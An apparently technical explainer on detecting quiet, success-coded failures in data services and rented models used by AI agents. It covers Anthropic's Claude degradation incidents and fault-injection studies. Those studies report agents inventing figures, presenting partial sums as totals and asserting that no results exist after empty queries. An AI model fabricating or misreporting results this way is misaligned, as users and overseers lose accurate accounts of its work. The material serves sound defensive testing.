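# Detecting quietly degraded or biased results from services an AI agent depends on

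## Quiet failures: what they are and two documented cases

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling other software and acting on the results. Companies that run agents rent much of that software, including data services, search and other models, from outside providers, and see only the answers it returns. Engineers handle visible failures well. A service that is down returns an error, and the calling program retries or stops, but a wrong answer that arrives on time, in the right format and with a success code triggers neither response.

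A city government auditor might use an agent to review the city's purchasing. The agent queries a records database for contracts, searches the web for news about the suppliers, and sends the longest contracts to a rented model, which summarizes their terms. The database, the search tool and the rented model are *components*, outside services whose output the agent uses. The model at the centre of the agent reaches them only through the *harness*, an ordinary program that sends the model's written requests and copies the results into its next input. Each request goes to an *endpoint*, the address at which a provider serves one named model or data service.

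Suppose the auditor wants every contract above $100,000 that the city signed in 2025. There are 340. The database's owner has capped replies at 100 rows, so the database returns 100 contracts and the standard success code. The harness passes the rows to the model, which adds up the amounts, and the auditor receives a tidy report that leaves out 240 contracts. This is a *quiet failure*: a response that reports success and looks normal but is wrong, incomplete, slanted or of lower quality than the provider promised.

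### Kinds of quiet failure

The most useful way to sort these failures is by what goes wrong.

| What goes wrong | In the auditor's case |
|---|---|
| Wrong value | The database lists a $1.2 million contract at $120,000. |
| Ignored condition | The database skips the date filter and returns contracts from every year. |
| Truncation | The database returns 100 of 340 contracts and no sign that more exist. |
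| Substituted or weakened model | The provider answers with a smaller model, or a compressed copy, under the name of the model the city pays for. |
| Slanted selection | The search tool ranks a supplier's press releases above newspaper reports about that supplier. |
| Throttling | The provider spends less computation on each answer once the agent's traffic grows, and gives no notice. |

These kinds of failure overlap, since a provider can throttle a customer by switching to a smaller model, but they leave quite different traces. Missing rows change a count, so anyone who knows the right count can notice. A slanted list of search results may contain nothing false. A weakened model still gives mostly good answers, and the only damage is a somewhat higher rate of bad ones.

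Whether the fault repeats also matters. A database that ignores a date filter today will probably ignore it tomorrow, so one well-chosen test finds the fault and a second confirms it. Other faults are intermittent and depend on which server answers, the length of the request, the hour or the customer. A test can miss such a fault because its request took a different path from the auditor's.

Quiet failures also differ in whether anyone benefits from them. Many are accidents that benefit nobody. Others save the provider money or steer business its way, and third-party resellers of models have an obvious incentive to serve a cheaper model than the one they advertise. This difference matters for testing because an accidental bug affects tests and ordinary requests alike, while a provider with something to hide may handle tests differently. It is also the hardest thing to establish from outside,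 since a bug and deliberate cost-cutting can produce the same bad answer.

### Announced routing and hidden weakening

Some providers tell users when they switch models. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests for possible misuse. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), requests that the classifiers link to cybersecurity, to biology and chemistry, or to distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competing one) go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions and promised to inform the user every time. Biology requests with possible harmful uses now go to Opus 5 instead, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

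An agent may not notice that its request was flagged. Heloir Yan (2026), in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, found from the developer documentation that the API, which other programs use to reach the model, behaves differently. By default, it answers a flagged request with a refusal that carries a success code, and gives the reason in a separate field. Developers who want the automatic switch to another model have to turn it on. A harness that checks only the success code will treat the refusal as finished work and move to the next step. Heloir Yan also pointed out that the figure of 5% of sessions suits chat. An agent's session can run to hundreds of calls, each of which may trip a classifier.

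The same launch included a different kind of safeguard. Willison, a blogger, quoted the model's 319-page safety document, or system card, in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*. In that passage, Anthropic said it would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models, without making this visible to users or switching to another model. After an outcry, the company told Wired that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible, as Willison (2026) reported on 11 June in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic had technically disclosed the practice, but a sentence in a long PDF doesn't help a program decide whether to trust a particular response. For an agent, routing counts as announced only if the notice arrives with the response and the harness reads it.

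### Claude in August and September 2025

In early August 2025, some users of Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse. By the end of the month, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, developers on Reddit, X and YouTube were sharing examples of broken or contradictory output, and some suspected that Anthropic was throttling the service or had quietly changed its models. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, published on 17 September 2025, traced the decline to three separate bugs in the systems that run the company's finished models for customers.

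One was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's systems sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a coming version with a longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. About 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. On 29 August the company made a routine change to load balancing, the way it spreads traffic over its machines, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during the episode had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

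Misrouting was concentrated among some users, which those averages don't show. The routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Some users therefore got repeated bad responses while others saw no problem, and both groups described their experience accurately. Fewer than 0.0004% of requests to Claude through Google's cloud were misrouted, compared with a peak of 0.18% on Amazon's. Stickiness would also have misled a tester. If every request ran an independent 0.8% risk, a batch of 100 test requests would have a 55% chance of including at least one misrouted request. The same 100 requests sent in a single conversation may reveal little more than one request would.

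The other two bugs appeared in the last week of August and affected how the next word was chosen. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software then picks one at random from the more likely candidates. On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured some servers that run on Google's TPU chips, and the error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. As a result, Thai or Chinese characters appeared in the middle of some English replies, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

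The remaining bug was in the compiler that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPU. Part of the calculation ran at 16-bit precision and part at 32-bit, so two steps could produce different results for which token was most likely, and that token was sometimes dropped before sampling. Anthropic had worked around the symptom with a patch in December 2024. In late August its engineers rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the cause, and removed the patch. This exposed another fault that the patch had been masking, in which a fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens returned completely wrong results under certain conditions. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the behaviour changed when engineers switched on their debugging tools. They confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5, saw user reports about Opus 3 that were consistent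 with it, and could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4. They stopped using the approximation and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

The routing error ran for 30 days before the first fix, which Anthropic did not finish rolling out until 18 September. Its evaluations, the test sets on which it scores its models, had not shown the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. Anthropic also conceded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so they could not see most of the bad answers. Symptoms also differed between platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody at first connected them with that day's load-balancing change, which looked like routine maintenance. In a Hacker News comment that appears in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals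 Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), Mike Hearn said he saw no sign of unit tests, small automatic checks of single pieces of code, and noted that the published test for the compiler bug merely printed its outputs.

Anthropic denied degrading its models deliberately, stating, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." On its earlier incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), it had also denied intentional degradation and thanked users whose detailed reports helped it isolate the bugs. The symptoms mostly support the denial, since inserting Thai into English sentences saves no money. Still, the approximate method was meant to make the service faster, so one of the three accidental failures came from an efficiency measure.

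### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Half a year later complaints came in again, this time about Claude Code. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic attributed them to three changes in the product and reported that the API had worked normally throughout. By this account, the fault lay in the harness, and a customer who tested the model's endpoint directly would have found nothing wrong.

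On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long pauses had made the program look frozen. This setting controls how long the model works through a problem before it answers. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results in much less time. Users saw a notice about the change, and most kept the new default. Many complained that the tool had become less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

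The change of 26 March introduced a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made its previous edits. To make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour idle, engineers meant to clear the old reasoning once, but the code cleared it on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Their usage limits also ran down faster than they expected, probably because the deletions kept forcing the system to reprocess text it would otherwise have cached. The faulty code had passed human and automated review, several layers of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. They fixed it on 10 April.

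Then, on 16 April, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request, that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss. During the investigation, engineers deleted prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

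Each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic had started investigating reports in early March, but at first it could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback or reproduce the problem in its own use and tests. Many employees were using a different build from the public one.

In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) reported that users had cancelled subscriptions, that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and that some customers felt "gaslit" because Anthropic had first implied that nothing was wrong. Many suspected that the company was short of computing power and was rationing it. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but maintained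 that the faults had specific technical causes. "We never intentionally degrade our models", it wrote in its own report. That statement is consistent with the reasoning bug but less consistent with the lower default effort, which Anthropic chose knowing that its tests showed slightly weaker results, although it told users and let them switch back.

The most detailed outside evidence came from a customer's logs. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) analyzes 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) credits the analysis to Stella Laurenzo. Between early February and mid-March, the number of files Claude read for each edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0, and edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% of all edits to 33.7%. Both shifts are large, involve things a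 program can count, and match what people complained about. But Claude wrote the analysis, most of the January logs were missing, and the customer had meanwhile gone from at most three parallel sessions to between five and ten or more, on new projects. The baseline was also unstable, with the weekly ratio of reads to edits dropping from 21.8 to 6.3 within the two weeks that the analysis treats as healthy.

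The decline in the logs also starts in mid-February, before any of the three changes that Anthropic named. Boris Cherny (bcherny) of the Claude Code team replied that one suspected cause, a setting that hid the model's reasoning, changed only the display. Cherny pointed instead to the lower default effort and to a 9 February change that let the model decide how long to reason. In another thread, Cherny examined sessions that had run at high effort throughout and found that the turns in which Claude invented facts contained no reasoning. The team was still investigating. The official list of causes may therefore be incomplete.

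A person using a tool directly can notice that its output has become careless and step in. In automated pipelines, according to a Reddit user quoted by InfoQ, such drops are "silent until 3 tasks downstream". The problem affects more than one company. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI opened an incident titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), which covered three parts of its API, and at first gave no cause.

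### What a detector needs

Any check for quiet failures needs a *reference*, a trusted source of correct or expected outputs to compare with the component's own. For the auditor's database, it might be twenty paper contracts. For the rented model, it might be a stock of answers from a period when the model worked well, or a copy that the city runs itself. Most Claude users had only their memory of how good the tool used to be. The customer with the logs had a real reference, but it changed over time.

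The check also needs a known *false alarm rate*, the share of healthy cases that it wrongly flags. Even at a rate of 5%, a daily check will raise about 18 false alarms a year on a component that never fails, enough that the auditor will probably stop reading them.

*Power* is the probability that a test flags a fault of a given size when the fault is present. It is lower for smaller faults. Suppose a healthy coding agent passes 80% of a set of tasks and a bad prompt change lowers that to 77%. With 100 task runs and a 5% false alarm rate, a test has about 20% power to detect the drop if the healthy pass rate is known exactly. Raising the power to 80% takes about 1,140 runs. If the tester also has to measure the healthy rate, it takes about 2,300 runs of each version. An agent that shows "no regression" on a few hundred tasks can therefore still have lost three percentage points. For a given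 number of runs, a more sensitive threshold increases power but also causes more false alarms.

This arithmetic is necessary because model outputs vary by design. The serving software draws tokens at random, so a healthy model can answer a question well and then answer it badly five minutes later. If the rented model misreads a certain clause in 10% of runs when healthy and 20% when weakened, and is weakened on one day in a hundred, a single misreading raises the probability that the model is weakened from 1% to about 2%. Eight misreadings in twenty independent runs raise it to about 39%, which justifies a proper investigation but is not enough to accuse anyone.

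Anthropic, as the provider, faced the same difficulty. Large providers receive complaints every day, even when everything works, and the early reports in both episodes looked like the usual ones.

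## How often an agent notices a wrong result unaided

An agent might notice a wrong result without a separate detector, because its model receives the task's requirements and every result. Researchers test this by *fault injection*. They put a program between an agent and its tools, deliberately alter some results and record what the agent does next. A tool here is anything the model can call through the harness, including all three of the auditor's components.

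### The broken calculator

The question goes back to *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), which tested five language models on 300 arithmetic problems. Each problem came with the output of a broken calculator, which changed a digit, flipped the sign, or added or dropped digits. The models tended to copy the wrong answer, sometimes with an invented justification, and scored up to 47% lower than they had with no calculator.

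A one-line warning that the tool could be wrong helped most of the models. With it, GPT-3.5, reasoning step by step, went from 46% correct to 81%. When asked only to accept or reject the calculator's answer, GPT-4 was right in 92% of cases without a warning. In the same task, smaller models began to reject correct answers too once they were warned. Models caught an error more often when its digits looked different from those of the right answer, and the size of the numerical error mattered much less. A $1.2 million contract listed at $120,000 would therefore be hard to catch, because only one zero is missing.

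Models have improved greatly since then, but arithmetic was also an easy test, because a model can check the answer to 9 × (20 + 7) by working it out itself. It can't check a figure such as what a city paid for snow ploughs that way.

### Noticing a fault in the middle of a task

An agent at work encounters a wrong value among many others while carrying out a plan, rather than being asked to grade a single answer. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested this situation in 1,920 trials on 24 tasks from a public benchmark, where agents handle simulated files, share trades, travel bookings and similar tasks. The trials used six models, with one reasoning model and one ordinary model from each of the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it acts.

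A fifth of the trials had no fault, and in the rest, one fault was set to occur once. Three types of fault produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The fourth let the call succeed but corrupted the result by shifting a number by 20 to 60%, dropping an item from a list or replacing a field. A separate language model, which did not know whether a fault had occurred, read the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It agreed with a human reader on 86% of a sample of 92 trials.

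| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Task ended in the same state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents reacted to explicit errors in 91.3% of trials. The three types of error call for quite different responses, but the reaction rates were within one percentage point of each other, which suggests that agents respond mainly to the error message. When there was no error message, the rate dropped to 58.8%.

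The roughly 59% report rate for wrong values overstates how often agents notice them. Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free trials in which the call had succeeded (first row), so some of their complaints about wrong values would have come anyway. If an agent that misses the fault still complains at that rate, agents notice only about 44% of wrong values, since 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.268 ≈ 0.59.

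The agent flags 59% of wrong results (its power) and 27% of correct ones (its false alarm rate). If one result in a hundred is wrong, a flag raises the probability that the result is wrong from 1% to about 2%. A harness that stopped work at every flag would do so for more than a quarter of correct results.

These figures are rough. With only 24 tasks, the 95% interval for wrong values runs from 46% to 71%. An agent that noticed a fault but didn't report it counts as having missed it. The 26.8% may also include some justified complaints, because the simulated services produce errors of their own. Kraishan excluded fault-free trials in which the judged call returned such an error, but an agent could still have been reacting to an earlier one.

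### Whether reasoning or reminders help

In Kraishan's three matched pairs, the reasoning models noticed wrong results less often than their counterparts, by 9.3 percentage points, but changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. Their final results were no better. The gap in noticing was widest for Qwen, at 16.6 points, and too small to be statistically reliable for DeepSeek. With only three pairs and this much variation, the results don't establish a general rule.

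By contrast, when Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, stopped four agents from writing out their reasoning before each action, the share of faulted runs that ended in a confident wrong answer rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. This is compatible with Kraishan's finding because Kraishan's ordinary models could still comment between calls, so that comparison was probably between some reasoning and more of it. Some reasoning seems to help, but the case for adding more is weak.

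Reminders to check have also had mixed results. For the Claude pair, Kraishan added a prompt instruction to check briefly after every call whether the result was as expected. The pair noticed wrong values 60.6% of the time without the instruction and 59.6% with it, effectively no change.

A longer prompt did much better on ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools from *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Its faults are either explicit or silent, and either temporary or permanent. The prompt told agents that tools might return bad data, what to look for, and what to do if a step proved impossible. On tasks with a temporary silent fault, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate rose from 6.75% to 43.25% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 5.75% to 27.75%. Some weaker models' success rates hardly changed. Even with the prompt, the average recovery rate was 37 points lower for silent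 faults than for explicit ones.

The improvement is real, but the silent faults in ToolMaze are easy to see. The instructions for generating them require that each be detectable by common sense alone. Typical examples are a negative price, or Tokyo's weather in reply to a question about Beijing. An agent that has been told to look can catch those, but it can't use common sense to catch a wrong contract price that is believable.

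### Noticing, replanning and recovering

An agent that notices a fault must still decide to act differently and then finish the task correctly. Studies that score only the final answer cannot separate these stages. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) found that altered results cut agents' success by 26 to 39 points, and notes that a wrong answer might come from an agent that believed the first result, checked it against more bad data, or obtained the right value and then drew the wrong conclusion. A better detector would help only the agent that believed the first result.

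The last column of the table can mislead on its own because it covers only the state of the simulated services, which doesn't change when an agent merely reads a wrong value. The auditor's agent could misreport every contract in the city and still score perfectly on this measure. Wrong values therefore appear to do almost no harm compared with Kraishan's baseline, in which two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time because models vary from run to run.

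Agents that noticed a fault, meaning they treated the result as a problem, recovered in 55.6% of trials, compared with 55.7% for agents that did not. Fault type confounds this comparison, because wrong values are the hardest fault to notice but one of the easier ones to recover from. Among faults of the same type, agents that noticed recovered more often, but the link weakened once Kraishan also allowed for differences between models.

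Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, followed the stages more closely in ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3. Each agent took over a partly completed e-commerce task whose history contained one wrong value, such as a customer interest recorded as "blockchain" instead of local sports. Repeating the original call would nearly always have returned the right value. The models noticed 21 to 34% of these errors, and their success rates fell from 72–83% with correct values to 28–40% with wrong ones. The noticing rates are lower than Kraishan's partly because Zhang and colleagues counted an error as noticed only if the agent also took some remedial action.

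Agents that noticed the error and repeated the call succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 39% for those that noticed it but did not repeat the call. Some fetched the right value and then overrode it with a rule of their own. Telling agents to question every result before using it increased how often they noticed errors more than how often they succeeded, and Claude Opus 4.8 noticed more errors but completed no more tasks.

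Agents also need to know which other tools they can use. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) used a program to flag suspicious results on difficult ToolMaze tasks and list other tools that could do the same job. Completion rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. In a follow-up test, the warning without the list had no measurable effect. A warning alone may not even stop the agent from using the value. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) found that agents often report a figure after being told that it failed a check.

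### Partial data and a second model

Kaynar and colleagues tested agents based on Llama 3.1 (in two sizes), DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Across 2,100 runs with nine kinds of fault, most of them explicit, they checked the agents' final answers against the truth. Depending on the model, 6 to 26% of runs ended in what the researchers call fabrication, a wrong or unsupported answer that the agent presents as fact.

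Partial data was the worst fault for every model. It led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs, compared with 15.3% when the system refused access to a file. In one case, an agent received half the data and reported its sum, $32,000, as the total revenue "across all rows", when the true total was $48,750. The fabrication rate when data was actually missing is probably higher than 38.3%, because in 84 of the runs the fault changed nothing, for instance when the result had only one row.

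Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated results in only 7% of runs and usually admitted failure. When the data was partial or garbled, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs, because nothing prompted them to retry.

The same team added a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as a monitor. After an error appeared, the monitor watched each step and could send the agent corrections. Before the agent submitted its answer, ordinary code also checked whether the figures appeared in the tool results or could be recomputed from them. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs, and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%.

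On partial data, though, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor never acted in 224 of those 324 runs, since a shortened result raises no error and a total computed from half the rows is consistent with those rows. A prompt that told agents never to invent values reduced fabrication overall but not on partial data, where the agent did not know that anything was missing.

### One agent in daily use

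All of these faults were artificial. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documented real ones in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and used eight model providers. Over eight weeks, the assistant had 22 failures that no automatic indicator showed, lasting from 13 hours to 60 days. A person reading the assistant's output caught about 70% of the quiet failures, although the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks.

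Sometimes the model made the failure harder to see. In one incident, error messages from a failed request ended up among the notes the model was supposed to summarize. The model wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), and the assistant sent it to the user as a routine digest. Wu later had a language model review each day's output. This review found real faults, including a fabrication, but it also reported a truncation that had not happened.

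Wu acknowledges that the 70% figure comes from one system with an unusually attentive operator. It also covers only failures that the tests missed and somebody eventually found, and many of them arose inside the assistant's own software rather than in an outside component. The case still shows that a system can pass a large set of tests while producing bad output for weeks, and that it is worth spending half an hour a week reading what the agent sends.

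### How far this applies to the strongest models

The studies by Kraishan and by Kaynar and colleagues mostly tested small or ageing models, so their exact rates are weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026. The strongest models in this group of studies are Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which Zhang and colleagues tested, and three GPT-5.6 models, which Dip and colleagues tested. The GPT-5.6 models gave wrong counts in about 70% of faulted runs. None of the studies tested an agent built on Claude Fable 5.

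Newer models probably notice more wrong results. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest detection rate of the ten models that Zhang and colleagues compared, though it still missed two errors in three. Detection may also improve more slowly than general ability. Among the open-weight models that Zhu and colleagues tested, a tenfold increase in size was associated with an 18-point rise in success on fault-free tasks but only a 5-point rise in recovery from faults.

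More capable models should be better at spotting absurd results and contradictions. But closer reading won't reveal a wrong value that is plausible and consistent with everything else the agent has read. A strong model might question a reply of exactly 100 contracts and query the database for a total, but it would need that second request to find the fault.

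## Checking data services with rules that correct answers must obey

A second request can expose a wrong answer even when nobody knows the right one. Suppose the auditor searches the database for contracts that mention snow ploughs, and the database reports 21 matches. Running the same search with a larger page size should change how many contracts arrive at once, but not the total number of matches. If the second reply reports 27 matches, at least one of the replies is wrong.

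In *Metamorphic Testing of RESTful Web APIs*, Segura, Parejo and colleagues found that the total number of matches reported by Spotify's web API could change with the number of results per page. A search for albums with the word "redhouse" reported 21 matches at 20 results per page and 27 at 50 per page. Spotify's developers traced the fault to the side effects of an earlier fix.

An *invariant* is a relation that must hold between the answers of any correctly working service. *Metamorphic testing* means sending related requests and checking the answers against an invariant. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed the method in a 1998 technical report, available online as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), for software already in use as well as software under test. It suits an agent's owner because it needs no stock of correct answers to compare against.

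Segura and colleagues sorted the relations that web APIs should obey into six kinds.

| Relation between the answers | In the auditor's case |
|---|---|
| Same items in any order | Sorting by date or by amount returns the same contracts. |
| Same items in the same order | Spelling out the default sort order changes nothing. |
| Subset | Every contract above $500,000 also appears among those above $100,000. |
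| No overlap | No contract appears in both the 2024 list and the 2025 list. |
| Parts that make up the whole | The departments' lists together contain every contract. |
| A known difference | Editing a contract's description changes that field and no other. |

To test the method, they planted 317 faults in four small APIs that students had built, and caught 302. Eight of the missed faults affected every answer in the same way, so comparing answers didn't reveal them. The other seven made the API return either nothing or everything, whatever the request. Such answers can still obey the rules, since an empty list is a subset of another empty list. On Spotify and YouTube, they found 11 problems using 60 relations, and the developers or other users confirmed 10 of them.

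Live data complicates the comparison because a new album can be added between two searches. The researchers therefore repeated any test that failed and recorded only failures that recurred. This avoids false alarms but also discards intermittent faults, which an agent's owner would want to know about. They mostly used searches with 50 or fewer results, because a large service may leave out results to respond faster.

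Thinking of the relations also takes some knowledge of the service, though language models can now draft them. *Multi-Agent LLM-based Metamorphic Testing for REST APIs* (2026) describes a system that wrote working tests for two real APIs. However, many tests of this kind stop before comparing results because the service crashes or departs from its documentation.

### Inspecting a service before an agent uses it

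A tester can make these comparisons before connecting an agent to a service. The tester can start with the service's *schema*, a machine-readable description of the requests it accepts. A schema names the parameters of a request, such as a year or a department, and may also list the values that each parameter can take. If it does, an ordinary program can reject any value not on the list before sending the request. Many providers give the permitted values only in a sentence for human readers, which an ordinary program can't use to check requests.

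*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) began with an audit of schemas, which requires sending no requests. Of 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API descriptions, 7.5% had a list of permitted values and 15.2% had at least one restriction that a program could check. Some of the other 85% need no restriction, since a search phrase, for instance, can be any text. But 40.1% of the descriptions had at least one restriction that was stated in prose and missing from the schema.

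Li and colleagues, for example, sent a commercial people-search service four requests that differed only in how the job level and company size were written. The service returned a success code for all four.

| Job level | Company size | Results |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | (no filter) | 160,884 |

The service expects "vp" for vice president and "51,200" for a range of 51 to 200 employees. The request for "vice_president" matched nothing, wrongly suggesting that companies of that size had no vice presidents. The hyphen in the size range was a worse mistake, because it made the service ignore the size filter and return 160,884 people, the same number as with no size filter and more than five times the correct number. A careful agent might question an empty result, but it has little reason to question a long list of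 real vice presidents.

The researchers automated this comparison. For each parameter, they sent a base call without it, a valid call with a permitted value, and an altered call with a value a language model might plausibly write instead, such as a synonym. They then compared the number of results and the first five rows. If the altered call returns the same results as the valid call, the service has handled the altered value correctly. If it returns the same results as the base call, the service has dropped the filter. If it returns nothing although the valid call found records, the service has treated an unrecognized term as a search with no matches.

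The comparison needs some safeguards. Li and colleagues sent each base call twice to see how much the data changed between identical calls, and one count went from 3,216,043 to 3,216,042. They also repeated every call that returned an error, because one provider responded to too many requests with the code that normally means an invalid request. They excluded 42 of the 135 parameters because even a valid value made no visible difference. Some services may have been ignoring those parameters altogether, so the true failure rate could be higher than the reported rate.

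The study scored 219 altered calls to services from 27 providers. Excluding calls that the services interpreted correctly despite the alteration, all 111 that involved a machine-checkable restriction returned an explicit error. Of the 61 that involved a restriction stated only in prose, 44 failed silently.

The perfect score is weak evidence about the providers. Every request went through Monid, a gateway that gives customers one connection to many services, and 110 of the 111 errors came from Monid's own schema checker, which rejected the requests before they reached a provider. The researchers are also affiliated with the company that runs Monid, as they disclose. The 44 silent failures are better evidence, since they happened at the providers after the gateway had accepted the requests. A schema checker stops only the mistakes that the schema rules out, so it is worth including in the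 harness but is not enough on its own.

The gateway's error messages were also more useful because an agent can use them to correct its request. They named the faulty parameter and listed its legal values, whereas the 14 rejections from providers contained only a generic "invalid input" message.

### What agents made of an empty result

Li and colleagues then gave twelve models ordinary tasks, such as finding engineers at US companies. The department filter accepted about 18 terms, but its description gave only one example, "executive". In all 88 attempts, the models failed to choose a suitable accepted term. When a description listed every accepted term, they failed in only 9 of 178 attempts.

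In 94 runs the agent's last query returned no rows. In 41% of these runs the agent told the user that no matching people existed, and in 28% it did so without any caveat. One agent reported that "there are no people working in engineering roles at US companies". In 12% of the runs the agent made up a figure, such as 5 to 7 million engineers.

Agents retried in 11 of the 94 runs and never recovered a result. Several changed the filter from "information security" to "security", and one of them then tried "cybersecurity", but the correct value was "it". One agent dropped the filter and received 42,619,384 results, which was a new quiet failure.

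Adding the accepted terms to the schema given to the model cut failures on the department filter from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. Ideally the provider makes this change, but an agent's developer can also make it, because the harness supplies the tool descriptions. Two other providers had no failures of this kind even before this change. One of them did not document its language codes, but the codes followed a public standard that the models had already learned.

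The hard part is learning which terms a service accepts, which Li and colleagues did by trial and error. An incomplete list can cause a fault that is even harder to detect. A car-listing service documented its condition filter as "used or new", although it also accepted "cpo" for certified pre-owned. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models sent "used" all 23 times and received 21 plausible cars of the wrong kind. The three-call comparison can't detect this, because the service filtered correctly by the value it was given. Still, the data and model calls for the whole study cost less than $8, so most developers could afford to inspect every service their agent uses.

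### Checking counts while the agent works

An inspection covers only the mistakes that the tester thought of, on the day of the test. The harness can also check each answer as it arrives. Dip and colleagues built a system called SilentGuard that does this, mainly with a rule about counts. For any two conditions A and B,

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A),

where N is the number of records that the service reports. The rule holds because every record that meets A either meets B or doesn't.

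Suppose the parks department has 120 contracts, of which the city awarded 45 without competitive bidding. The agent requests the department's no-bid contracts and gets 45. The harness then requests the parks contracts that did go through bidding and gets 75, then requests all parks contracts and gets 120. The answer passes because 45 + 75 = 120. A service that ignores the bidding filter would return 120 contracts for all three queries and fail the check, because 120 + 120 does not equal 120. Without the harness, the agent would see only the first reply, and 120 no-bid contracts is a plausible number for a department.

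Other faults also break the rule. If the service joins conditions with "or" instead of "and", the two counts on the left add up to N(A) plus the size of the entire database. The auditor's truncated list from 2025 would also fail. With a cap of 100 rows, the service would return 100 large contracts, at least one smaller contract, and 100 contracts for the whole year, so the two parts would add up to more than the total.

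Testing B does not check whether the service applied A. If it ignored the department filter instead, all three queries would cover the whole database and the parts would still add up to the total. SilentGuard therefore repeats the test for every condition, which takes two extra queries per condition. In a trial of the harness without a model, checking the conditions in random order and stopping at the first failure caught 97.2% of faulty results, as many as the full check. It took an average of 2.3 extra queries on faulty results and 5.2 on healthy ones, with no false alarms.

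Database testers have used the same principle for years. In *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning* (2020), Rigger and Su found 77 logic bugs by splitting queries into parts whose combined results should match the original query's. *Constant Optimization Driven Database System Testing* (2025) explains that their method uses three parts because a condition can be true, false or, when a field is blank, unknown.

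SilentGuard leaves out the third part. If ten of the 75 parks contracts have a blank bidding field, a healthy database may return counts of 45 and 65, which add up to 110 instead of the full 120, and the harness will raise a false alarm. A third query, for blank fields, would bring the sum back to 120. The two-part rule held on all 25 live queries that Dip and colleagues tried, but that is a small sample, and city records are probably messier than the research databases they used.

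### Checking the filters themselves

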